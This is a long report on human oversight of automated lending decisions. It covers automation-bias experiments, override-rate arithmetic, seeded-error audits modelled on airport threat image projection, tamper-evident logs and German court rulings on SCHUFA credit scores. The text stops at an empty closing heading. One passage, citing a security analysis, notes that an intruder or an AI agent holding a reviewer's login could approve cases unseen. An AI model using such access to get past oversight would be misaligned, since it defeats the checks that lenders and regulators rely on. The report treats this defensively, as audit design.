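A bank might try to make Novak more like Meyer by having the software explain each refusal. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, with 228 evaluators who screened 48 proposals and made 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some also saw a written rationale. The rationales made evaluators more inclined to follow the AI but did not improve their decisions compared with the recommendation alone. The AI influenced people most when it recommended rejection, which fits the Greek teachers' deference to harsh scores.

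A later version of the paper is more critical of explanations. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes that version's finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. The rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a flawed recommendation. Evaluators who saw rationales also turned down more proposals that an expert panel thought should advance. Decisions were judged correct if they matched the panel's opinion, but experts can also misjudge early ideas, so a "wrong" decision here is less certain to be wrong than an incorrect income on a loan file.

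*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier write-up by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, emphasized that evaluators who engaged more deeply with the task overrode the AI more often, especially when they had a rationale to read. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that careful readers use an explanation to question the AI's advice, while careless readers stop checking the advice once they have an explanation.

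People also seem to catch more of an AI's mistakes when it gives an explanation they can check. Cohen and colleagues (2026), as described in SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), gave people an AI's help with visual puzzles and with logic questions from the US law school admission test. On the puzzles, people who read the AI's explanation caught 16.2 per cent of its mistakes, while people who saw only its estimated probability of being right caught 37.5 per cent. Each group had just 20 people, and the differences among the four kinds of AI help tested narrowly missed statistical significance. On the logic questions, people who read the explanation were right more often than the AI itself. They caught 47.5 per cent of its mistakes, compared with 35 per cent for people who saw the probability.

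A reader can check an explanation of a logic question against the passage it discusses, but to check a verbal explanation of a visual pattern, the reader has to translate it back into shapes. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had proposed a similar account after five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier. A loan officer can check "the applicant's rent exceeds half of her income" against the file in a minute, but has nothing to check if the explanation is "the applicant resembles earlier customers who defaulted."

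Eye tracking supports the suspicion that some people read the explanation instead of the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants who received explanations looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about, but they accepted the advice about as often as before. A verifier who knew only that the system provided explanations and that users valued them would have had no reason to suspect this.

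In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (*AI & Society*, 2025), a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti similarly conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often do not make decisions more accurate. Very technical or misleading explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. Romeo and Conti expect more from measures that get people to put effort into verification.

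Warnings are easier to provide than explanations, and under the AI Act they may be all that a provider offers. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked 175 students to diagnose a fictitious disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in an image. An AI advised them on 60 images and gave wrong advice on 10, all of the same type. One group read beforehand that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 per cent were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy.

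Students who had read nothing made more and more mistakes on these images as the AI-assisted phase went on. Those who had read about the 20 per cent error rate stayed cautious, and by the second half they made significantly fewer mistakes than the uninformed group. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the risk of error rather than accuracy, but the difference between the two informed groups was not statistically significant, so the evidence is stronger for giving an error rate than for wording it a particular way. Afterwards, the uninformed group estimated the AI's error rate more accurately than either informed group. They had a fair idea of how often it failed and still followed it. This is a reason to doubt that awareness of automation bias, the standard in the AI Act, protects anybody by itself.

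A general warning about errors and bias also helped in a second experiment. In a third, the warning gave some protection, but students with the AI still made more errors than students who worked without one. Vicente and Matute also varied whether the AI wrongly reported disease or wrongly ruled it out, and found no effect on how readily people followed it. That is some evidence against a general rule that people defer more to harsh judgements, although a diagnosis is not harsh in the way a low mark or a rejection is.

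In a flight-simulator experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training focused on automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the system didn't flag), perhaps because it is easier to question an alert than to notice that one is missing. A bank officer with similar training might reject more wrong refusals but still miss fraud that the software has not flagged.

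### Workload, accuracy and accountability

People tend to rely on a system more when they have a heavier workload or less time, when it recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis, and when it does not show its confidence level in each case. Jovchevski and colleagues take these factors from a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010). They add that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, such as reading scans, so a lighter caseload reduces the risk without removing it. Novak has six minutes per file, which would be enough for some checking.

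Advice can also stop people from admitting that they do not know. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports a study in which access to AI advice reduced the share of "I don't know" answers from 44 to 3 per cent, while accuracy fell from 27 to 9 per cent. A loan officer who is unsure should ask for another document, but a recommendation on the screen makes it easier to decide without one.

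A more accurate system can make the reviewer less careful. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022), recruiters who received better AI assessments of CVs examined the CVs less closely and performed worse than recruiters who received deliberately imperfect assessments. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* that paying people to stay alert becomes harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. Reviewers of a reliable system rarely find mistakes, so they have little to show for checking.

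Suppose a bank officer reviews a model's advice on 10,000 applications. If the model errs once in 100 cases and the officer catches 60 per cent of the errors, the officer corrects 60 and misses 40. The bank then buys a better model that errs once in 1,000 cases, and the officer relaxes and catches only 20 per cent of the errors. The officer now corrects 2 and misses 8. Applicants are better off, although the officer has almost stopped influencing the results. A regulator who cares only about bad refusals would welcome the new model, but one who has to enforce a ban on machine decisions would have more reason to worry than before.

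In a fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues, participants used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, even the best division of work between people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. In work of that kind, employers will keep a human in the loop mainly because a rule requires it, so they will have little reason of their own to make sure the human is paying attention.

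Adding another reviewer may not help much. In the same flight-simulator experiment on training, two-person crews were as likely as solo participants to follow wrong automated directives and to miss events the automation had not flagged. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match. This relies on one noticing what the other misses, which is less likely when both have seen the same machine's output. However, the Act requires them to verify the match separately, whereas the crews shared a cockpit.

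Making people accountable has a mixed record too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some of the professional pilots they observed in simulated flights that they would have to account for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. A bank can write accountability into a job description, where an inspector can read it, but neither can look up whether employees feel accountable.

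### Inferring judgement from a signature

An inspector can't tell how often people defer to the software just from how often they agree with it, because they would sometimes have reached the same answer on their own. In the study of innovation proposals, evaluators who saw the AI's recommendations agreed with them about 75 per cent of the time, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. But evaluators who never saw the recommendations reached the same answer as the AI 54 per cent of the time. If the advice pushed nobody away from the AI's answer, it changed about 21 decisions in every 100.

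Colorado's proposed presumption of material influence would cover all 75 matching decisions. If influence means that the advice changed the result, this presumption would be right for 21 of them (28 per cent), and the opposite presumption, that a person who signs has decided independently, would be wrong for those 21. Nobody could tell from the files which decisions they were. The experiment could estimate the average effect of the advice only because some evaluators worked without the AI. A bank that shows every officer the recommendation has no such comparison group, so it could not make the same estimate.

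People can also override a machine more often without making better decisions. In Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, De-Arteaga describes a study in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanations highlighted gender than when they highlighted relevance to the task, because they suspected bias. These overrides were no more accurate than the others, but a regulator that set a minimum override rate would have counted them as better oversight.

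An inspector can't rely on the reviewers' own accounts either. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots, when describing how they had reached a decision, tended to remember seeing cues they had expected but that had not been there. Novak might sincerely remember checking the payslips without having done so.

A person with the authority and information to object will probably object to some wrong recommendations, as staff did at the Allegheny hotline. But an outsider cannot infer from that person's presence what share of the errors they catch. The experiments do not supply a figure either, because the share changes with the task, the explanation, the direction of the error and the quality of the AI. Neither a bank nor a regulator could therefore use the results from the hotline staff or the radiologists to prove how alert the bank's own officers are. They would need evidence about those officers,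 such as judgements recorded before the advice appeared or responses to recommendations known to be wrong.

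## Can an auditor tell human judgement from rubber-stamping?

An auditor can tell human judgement from rubber-stamping at a busy loan desk, but usually not from the records a bank already keeps. Override rates, review times and written reasons are easy to collect but also easy to fake. To get better evidence, the auditor has to interfere with the work by planting wrong recommendations, making officers judge before they see the advice, or changing the advice at random. None of these measures shows all three facts about the human: that a person acted, was able to judge, and could have changed the result.

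### The override rate

How often a reviewer overrides a model depends on the model's error rate, *e*, the reviewer's catch rate, *c*, and the wrongful override rate, *f*, which is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Together they give

override rate = *e·c* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

The table applies the formula to four imaginary reviewers, each with 10,000 recommendations.

| Reviewer | *e* | *c* | *f* | Wrong recommendations caught | Correct recommendations rejected | Override rate |
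|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2% | 80% | 1% | 160 of 200 | 98 | 2.6% |
| Careless | 2% | 5% | 0.5% | 10 of 200 | 49 | 0.6% |
| Careful, with a better model | 0.2% | 80% | 0.2% | 16 of 20 | 20 | 0.4% |
| Rejects at random | 2% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 5 of 200 | 255 | 2.6% |

The override rate distinguishes the careful reviewer from the careless one when both use the same model. But the careful reviewer with the better model overrides less often than the careless reviewer with the worse one, so a regulator who treated low rates as suspicious would investigate the careful reviewer. An officer who reads nothing can also match the careful reviewer's rate by rejecting 26 files per 1,000 at random.

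*e* therefore matters as much as the override rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine that sometimes errs is not reviewing. That is true only over a long run of decisions, since even an officer as careful as Meyer can easily confirm 100 recommendations in a row. Lenders also struggle to measure *e* for refusals, because an applicant who never got the loan cannot show that they would have repaid it.

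An auditor learns more by re-examining the overrides. When the model errs 2 per cent of the time, 62 per cent of the careful reviewer's overrides in the table are right, compared with 17 per cent of the careless reviewer's and 2 per cent of the random rejecter's. The auditor has to work out the right answer for only a few dozen files instead of thousands. Following some of those files to the final letter also shows whether the bank acts on a rejection, which is half of the third fact.

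An overall override rate can hide a reviewer who checks only one kind of decision. *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs up the successful candidates but rejects others with a click because of a low score. Similarly, a loan officer who studied every proposed approval but accepted every proposed refusal without checking it could still have an acceptable overall rate. The auditor should calculate the rate for refusals separately.

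In 2019 the ICO proposed that organisations flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The second condition protects Meyer, who agrees with the model because it is right, but it doesn't specify how Meyer could demonstrate a genuine assessment.

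### Time and written reasons

A very short review time can show that the reviewer had no time to judge. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, cites reports of military officers approving a system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds. A longer time, such as Novak's six minutes, shows only that the file was open. The bank could also log scrolling and mouse movements, but Novak could scroll while talking on the phone or have a small program do it.

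Comparing times across files is a more demanding test, since an officer who reads the files should take longer on a thick one than a thin one. It would expose an officer who waits a fixed time before signing off, unless the files are all similar. The auditor should also ask for the officers' targets, because Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. If a bank expects 120 files in an eight-hour shift, its officers have an average of four minutes for each, regardless of its oversight policy.

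Some regulators set working time directly. *Science Security* (2018), CASRA's newsletter on aviation security research, explains that EU rules normally limit airport staff who screen cabin baggage to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. An inspector can check this rule from a roster. The limit makes good judgement more likely, but a rested screener can still be inattentive.

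Written reasons seem to show more directly what the officer thought. In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the ICO asks organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. But if officers must explain only their disagreements, agreeing is easier. A bank could avoid this by requiring reasons for agreement too, and an auditor could then re-examine a sample of the agreements.

Reasons were better evidence when a person had to read the file to write an accurate paragraph about it. The software at both loan desks now drafts that paragraph, and it can cite the applicant's rent and payslips as precisely as Meyer could. An auditor could switch off the drafting for a sample of files, but the officers would notice. An auditor can still use the reasons to find neglect. If the model misread an income and the officer's signed explanation repeats the wrong figure, the officer probably didn't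 check the payslip.

### Planting wrong recommendations

A seeded-error test measures the catch rate directly. The auditor takes an old application that clearly deserved approval and changes one thing, for example by making the model read a monthly income of €3,400 as €1,400. The model now recommends refusal, but the correct payslip is still in the file. The auditor adds the case to an officer's queue and records what happens. This tests whether the officer would have rejected a wrong recommendation, which is the part of the third fact that ordinary approvals leave open. If the officer rejects the recommendation and the auditor lets the case reach the next step before withdrawing it, the test also shows whether the bank acts on the rejection.

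The design of a planted-error test affects what an auditor can conclude from it. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, has the tester settle the right answer independently, keep a verified version, and then introduce a single known error. A bank's auditor could give the verified version to other officers to see whether they object to something besides the planted error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested AI models as reviewers of restaurant recommendations, always displayed the evidence that exposed each error, so a reviewer who missed one could not blame missing information. A loan officer would likewise need to see the payslip that exposes the error.

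Suppose an officer catches 10 of 50 planted errors. The best estimate of the catch rate is 20 per cent, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 33 per cent. This interval excludes both the careful reviewer's 80 per cent and the careless reviewer's 5 per cent. With 2 catches out of 10 planted errors, the interval would run from about 6 to 51 per cent, too wide to be much use.

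Waiting for 50 natural errors would take far longer. At 100 cases a week, the officer would see 50 errors in about half a year if the model erred 2 per cent of the time, but in nearly five years if it erred 0.2 per cent of the time. Someone would also have to find out which recommendations were wrong. The planted test needs 50 cases at either error rate, and the auditor knows the answers in advance.

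The auditor has to count rejections of correct recommendations as well as caught errors, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI system as signal detection, the task of picking out meaningful signs from a background of harmless ones. In those terms, a discerning officer's catch rate is well above their wrongful override rate, while the two rates are equal for an officer who rejects at random.

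The result also depends on which errors the auditor plants. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and review tools. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. People may miss different kinds of errors, but a bank that planted only misread incomes would not learn whether its officers notice a missing document.

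Litvak notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. Checking this gets harder as AI improves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how to measure the time AI saves, was meant to compare planted errors with those the AI drafter made on its own, but the drafter made none in 140 documents.

### Imaginary guns in real luggage

Many airports already run seeded-error tests routinely. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener should flag it, and the system records the response and gives feedback. At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before screening bags again. The reports that CASRA describes list hit rates, which roughly correspond to *c*, and alarm rates for bags without a test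 image, which roughly correspond to *f*, although some of those alarms may be justified.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88 per cent at one European airport. They had 51 screeners rate 600 of the airport's test images, and about a third looked unrealistic. The share was 65 per cent for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for those projected onto a bag. Some weapons seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others were in places no terrorist would choose, such as on top of a small purse.

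Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners detect. It is still useful for comparing screeners, because those with higher hit rates also do better in a separate certification test. A bank's results could likewise show that Meyer catches far more than Novak, but they would be a less reliable measure of how many real errors either of them catches.

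The tests also change how people work. People find rare things harder to spot, and the false images make weapons appear more often. *Counting the Bandages* illustrates the effect with simulated reviewers checking documents, 30 per cent of which contained an error. All 40 reviews included at least one check against the source when the reviewers knew the true rate, but 29 of 40 included none when they believed it was 3 per cent. A bank that plants errors all year may therefore make its officers more careful as well as measuring how careful they are. A single announced audit would measure alertness that could fade once the auditor left.

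Such a programme can decay, as it did at American airports. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that nearly 14 per cent of airports submitted no threat image results in fiscal year 2013. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had switched the tests off for long periods on some new X-ray machines because of software problems. It also had no process for checking whether every airport had reported, but introduced one after the audit.

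The TSA also sends people through checkpoints with prohibited items. Local staff used to run these covert tests. In 2015 the agency hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than in the local tests. TSA officials suspected the local tests had not stayed secret. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding people screeners would not recognise. Banks that test their own staff should expect similar leaks, even if nobody intends to cheat.

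According to GAO, the TSA concluded in 2017 that threat image projection keeps screeners vigilant but does not provide the right information for designing their training. Planted errors could likewise show an auditor that Novak isn't reading the files, without showing whether the cause is boredom, workload or a manager who discourages overrides.

### Judging first, and changing the advice

An officer who records a judgement before seeing the model's advice gives the auditor evidence that they can judge a file without it. Suppose Meyer judges 100 files this way, disagrees with the model on 15, and still disagrees on 3 after seeing its advice. The override rate is 3 per cent, but the auditor can also see from the record that the advice changed Meyer's mind in 12 cases. Some of those changes may have been improvements, so the auditor can re-examine the 15 files to find out how often Meyer gave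 way to a wrong recommendation.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests tracking how many decisions have such a record and how often the first judgement differs from the model's answer. An officer can game both figures by learning to predict that answer, or by asking a chatbot on a phone. The method is also slow, because the officer has to read every file before the software can help. A bank that bought the software to save time will want to use the method on only a sample of files.

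The bank normally has no decisions made without the machine. Withholding the advice on randomly chosen files provides some, so the auditor can compare refusal rates with and without advice. But an officer can see that the advice is missing. Novak could work properly on those files and go on confirming everything else unread, so the comparison shows Novak's ability but is little evidence of how Novak usually works.

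The auditor can avoid this problem by altering the advice. She picks 100 files and shows the reviewer a recommendation to refuse on a random half and to approve on the other half, whatever the model recommended. Novak refuses all 50 files marked for refusal and none of the 50 marked for approval, so the advice moves Novak's refusal rate by 100 percentage points. Suppose Meyer refuses 40 of the files marked for refusal and 35 of those marked for approval, a difference of 10 points with a 95 per cent interval from about −7 to 27. The auditor doesn't need to know which applicants deserved a loan, because random assignment makes the two groups similar on average.

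This is the most direct test of whether the officer's judgement affects the result. Good advice should influence a careful officer in borderline cases, so some difference is normal. A difference close to 100 points across clear-cut files is strong evidence of rubber-stamping, while a moderate one may reflect reasonable trust. The auditor also has to change the displayed score and explanation to match the new recommendation, or an alert officer will spot the test.

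### Objections to testing people at work

Officers may learn to recognise the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners could end up looking for signs of a fake image instead of for weapons. Loan officers could notice an old date or a reused name, or warn each other. The auditor can reduce the risk by copying mistakes the model has made, giving each officer different cases and replacing the cases often. If officers can recognise a test only by comparing the payslip with the model's figure, looking for tests makes them do the check their job requires.

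A regulator that required a minimum override rate instead of using the tests would reward the random rejecter in the table, who overturns 255 correct recommendations to catch 5 wrong ones. If some of those correct recommendations were approvals, creditworthy people would be refused loans. A minimum catch rate on planted errors is harder to game, provided the regulator also limits wrongful overrides.

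Planting errors in live decisions raises an ethical problem, because a missed error could cause a real applicant to be refused. An imaginary gun in baggage screening carries less risk, since the worst likely result is a delay while someone searches the bag. A bank can test officers with closed or invented applications and block the decision letter. However, a conscientious officer who phoned an invented applicant would discover the test unless the auditor had arranged for someone to play the part. Altering advice on open applications is riskier, and a second officer should review each of those cases from scratch before the bank decides.

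The tests also deceive employees. The bank can make them fairer by telling employees that tests take place, without saying when, and by using poor results for retraining before it considers discipline. This also gives colleagues less reason to warn each other. The ICO's toolkit includes "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. But the ICO lists this only as an option, while it expects organisations to keep logs and make caseloads manageable.

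### Records that the bank writes itself

The law requires logging more clearly than any other part of an audit. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, though financial rules may require banks to keep records for longer. The EU has agreed to delay the Act's logging duties, among others.

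The logs exist mainly to trace how the system operated. The Act sets out minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. A lender's log could comply without showing what the officer read or thought. Six months is also short for an audit that relies on errors the model happens to make. An officer who handles 100 cases a week would see about 52 wrong recommendations in that time if the model errs in 2 per cent of cases, but only about 5 if it errs in 0.2 per cent.

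Even establishing that a person acted depends on security. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, analyse oversight as an IT system that someone might attack. An intruder who steals a reviewer's login can approve cases, and the system will treat the approvals as the reviewer's own. An AI agent with the login could do the same. A reviewer who gives in to bribery or threats can hide the results if they can also edit the log.

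Ditz and colleagues recommend encryption, intrusion detection, training against phishing and bribery, secure channels for whistleblowers, and simulated attacks. Most of these protect the bank from outsiders and from its own staff. But in their model, management has more power over the oversight system than the reviewers do, and management may have the most to hide if the bank itself is subject to a ban.

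A tamper-evident log, which lets anyone detect later changes, deals with part of this problem. The software gives each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Editing an old entry changes its code and every code after it. If the bank sends the latest code to the regulator each day, it can't quietly rewrite last month's decisions, because the codes would no longer match. Proposals for records that rival states could check use related methods.

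The codes cannot detect entries that were misleading from the start. The log records Novak's click in the same way as Meyer's. A decision that was never logged breaks no code, but an auditor can look for missing entries by comparing the log with the bank's letters and accounts. To avoid the weaknesses of the American airport tests, the auditor should also choose the cases, keep the answer key, and treat missing data as a finding.

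### What audit frameworks ask for

Few frameworks require anyone to test the reviewers. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's requirements into a list of checks. Each check is either a control, which concerns procedures and documents, or a test, which measures how something behaves. All seven checks for human agency and oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over and that the logs are tamper-evident, while five of the seven checks for technical robustness are tests. An auditor who followed the oversight list could therefore pass Novak's desk.

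Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting who oversees a system, what authority they have, and how they record their reasons. When they applied it to a hiring process, they noticed that two overseers with overlapping roles might each leave the responsibility to the other. Documentation can reveal such flaws before anyone makes a bad decision, but it doesn't measure how many errors the overseers catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, argues that evaluators should measure detection, the quality of interventions and the time they take, not merely check for an approval step.

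Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first, then an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. They leave open how often to repeat the experiment, and whether to do so after each software update or change of staff. An update is a good reason to repeat it, because a new model may make different mistakes from those the officers have learned to spot.

They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. None of the laws that apply to the two loan desks sets a minimum catch rate. An officer who catches 10 of 50 planted errors is reviewing badly but does sometimes change the result. The auditor could report the catch rate, but a court would still have to decide whether that level of review amounts to a human decision.

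Small lenders pose a practical problem, because 50 planted applications would make up one file in eleven for an officer who handles 500 real ones a year. The auditor could instead give five to each of ten officers and pool the results. But if nine officers caught 80 per cent of the errors and one caught 5 per cent, the pooled rate would be about 73 per cent, and the bank would look fine while one officer rubber-stamped 500 decisions a year.

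## Can limits on automated credit decisions be enforced?

European courts and regulators have enforced limits on automated credit decisions, but mostly without finding out whether anyone at the lender read the file. They have looked at how lenders respond to credit scores and whether refused applicants get a real explanation. American law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The leading European case concerns a woman whom the court papers call OQ.

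### A score that counts as a decision

In July 2018 OQ applied to the German lender TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. TeamBank asked SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, for OQ's score, which estimates how likely a person is to pay. The score was 85.96 per cent. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, TeamBank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of OQ missing a payment.

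OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, which groups people with similar characteristics and predicts that each person will behave as their group has. It refused to reveal how much each characteristic counted, calling this a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020. She challenged the rejection in Wiesbaden's administrative court, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). The court's answer in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) went against SCHUFA.

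The Court read "decision" in the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. The ban also requires a significant effect on the person, and the score has that effect on OQ if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The Court held that the score is then itself an automated decision, and the agency may not produce it unless one of the GDPR's exceptions applies.

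Under this reasoning, the decision is made before any loan officer sees the file. Even if TeamBank had hired someone like Novak to sign every refusal, the signature would have made no difference as long as TeamBank still relied strongly on the score. The Court wanted to close a gap between the two companies. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

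### Proof from outcomes

The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The Court of Justice used this finding as evidence that banks rely strongly on the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2021), a German data protection authority, had also described banks treating even a rating of "moderately creditworthy" as an unquestionable fact and usually refusing the loan.

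A regulator can gather this kind of evidence without knowing what any officer was thinking. SCHUFA has a record of which score it sent and when, and the bank has a record of whom it refused. The regulator can obtain both sets of records and match them.

However, a high refusal rate can overstate the scores' influence on officers. Officers who had never seen the scores would have refused some of the same applicants, because the missed payments that lowered the scores also appear in the files. The Court's judgment does not estimate how many, or give the number of applications on which "almost all cases" is based.

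A regulator could get better evidence from applicants close to the bank's cut-off. Suppose the bank treats any score below 90 per cent as poor. Applicants scoring 89.5 and 90.5 per cent are almost equally likely to repay, so officers who judged each file on its merits would refuse similar shares of both, perhaps 45 and 42 per cent. If the bank actually refuses 96 per cent of applicants just below the line and 12 per cent of those just above it, the cut-off explains nearly all the difference. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It requires a few hundred past decisions near the line but no planted errors, and officers cannot behave better for the test because the decisions are already made.

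A jump at the cut-off shows that the score determines the result, but not whether officers read the files. If the bank told its staff to refuse everyone below 90 per cent, Meyer's decisions would show the same jump as Novak's, however carefully Meyer read the files. This matters little under the SCHUFA ruling, which depends on the lender's reliance on the score, not the officer's diligence. A bank can also blur the jump by combining the score with other figures, which is a more serious problem. TeamBank confirmed that it obtained a SCHUFA score for every application, but argued that it also considered income, debts and other factors.

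Another test is how a lender treats applicants whose scores conflict with their files. OQ had kept up her mortgage commitments and had no missed payments on record, so her payment history gave an officer little reason to refuse her. If a lender also refuses nearly all applicants like her, their payment records cannot explain the refusals. The regulator would still have to rule out other reasons, such as low income.

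### How strong is "strongly"?

The Court set no threshold. The English text of its judgment refers both to a lender that "draws strongly" on a score and to a score that plays a "determining role". A lender could draw strongly on a score, a payslip and an interview without any one of them determining the decision. The German text uses *maßgeblich*, which can mean "significant" or "decisive", and German courts soon disagreed about what it required and who had to prove it.

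In *Reine Scorewerterstellung und -weitergabe stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung dar* (2025), the LG Nürnberg-Fürth held that credit scoring counts as an automated decision only if the lender bases its decision on the score without drawing on further information, and that judges must examine how each lender uses the score. The claimant blamed his score for a bank's refusal to give him an ordinary current account. But the credit agency's records indicated that it had sent the bank no score, because he appeared in a public register of debtors. Such records can disprove a claim quickly, even when nobody can reconstruct the bank's reasoning.

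Three months later, another court, LG Bayreuth, took a much broader view in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). The claimant had asked a series of banks for consumer loans of around €2,500 to €3,000, and all had refused. The court presumed that banks which paid for scores had relied on them, unless the agency could show otherwise. It added that in mass lending it would be highly unusual for anyone to re-examine a refusal individually after a bad score, though for larger loans lenders might treat the score as one factor among several. The claimant won €3,000 in damages.

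Payment for a score shows that a bank finds it useful, not that it decides the outcome, since banks also pay people to check payslips. The point about mass lending is more persuasive, because a lender earns too little on a €2,500 loan to pay for much of an officer's time. Even so, the court required the claimant to establish that each bank had refused her a specific loan. It also rejected her request for a general order against automated scores, because their legality depended on the individual case. Such lawsuits can correct particular refusals, but SCHUFA handles about 320,000 enquiries a day, too many for courts to examine individually.

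Appeal courts were more sceptical. OLG Nürnberg (2025) put the burden of proof on the applicant and excused the agency from supplying evidence about its customers' decisions, because the agency could not see how those decisions were made either. OLG Bamberg said in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) that an automated decision must take legal effect directly, without a third party intervening on its own responsibility. This is close to SCHUFA's original argument, and it would give lenders a reason to put a signature like Novak's between the score and the refusal.

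### Who checks the lender?

A credit agency might try to comply with the rule by controlling what its customers do with a score. The agency in the Bayreuth case said its contracts prohibited customers from processing the score further by automated means. Such a clause would not stop a bank from paying Novak to confirm every refusal. The agency would also have trouble detecting a breach, and it would lose income if it cut a customer off.

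A credit agency does have some relevant evidence, though, because lenders regularly report loans to it. It could count how often a low score it sent to a particular bank was followed by a new loan from that bank. If this almost never happened, the agency would have grounds to ask the bank for an explanation. The figure would be only a first indication, since some applicants withdraw or borrow elsewhere. The Bayreuth court also noted that the agency in its case had contracts with the banks and could easily have asked them about the refusals.

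Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since given SCHUFA a reason to ask. On 21 October 2026, the court introduced a presumption, discussed in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), that SCHUFA's score caused a refusal if the lender refused the contract shortly after receiving it. An applicant therefore no longer needs the bank's internal documents. To rebut the presumption, SCHUFA will probably need evidence from the lender that somebody judged the application on other grounds.

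Like Colorado's proposed presumption about AI outputs, the German one will sometimes be wrong about a lender whose officers did use their own judgment. It also depends on timing, so a lender could delay refusals by a few weeks to weaken the apparent connection. But it puts the burden on a company that has a contract with the lender and is much better placed to get evidence than a refused applicant.

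The federal court's judgments also restricted the right to an explanation. The appeal court in Dresden had required SCHUFA to disclose how it weights its criteria, almost regardless of circumstances. *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the federal court set aside the lower-court judgments in all four cases and sent the cases back, so SCHUFA does not have to provide further information for now. A person can demand a detailed explanation only after a score has had noticeable consequences for a contract. Hubrig objects that this lets people examine the system only after it has harmed them. The restriction also stops consumer groups from studying how SCHUFA's scores work through large numbers of routine requests, although regulators have their own investigative powers.

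### Explanations of a score

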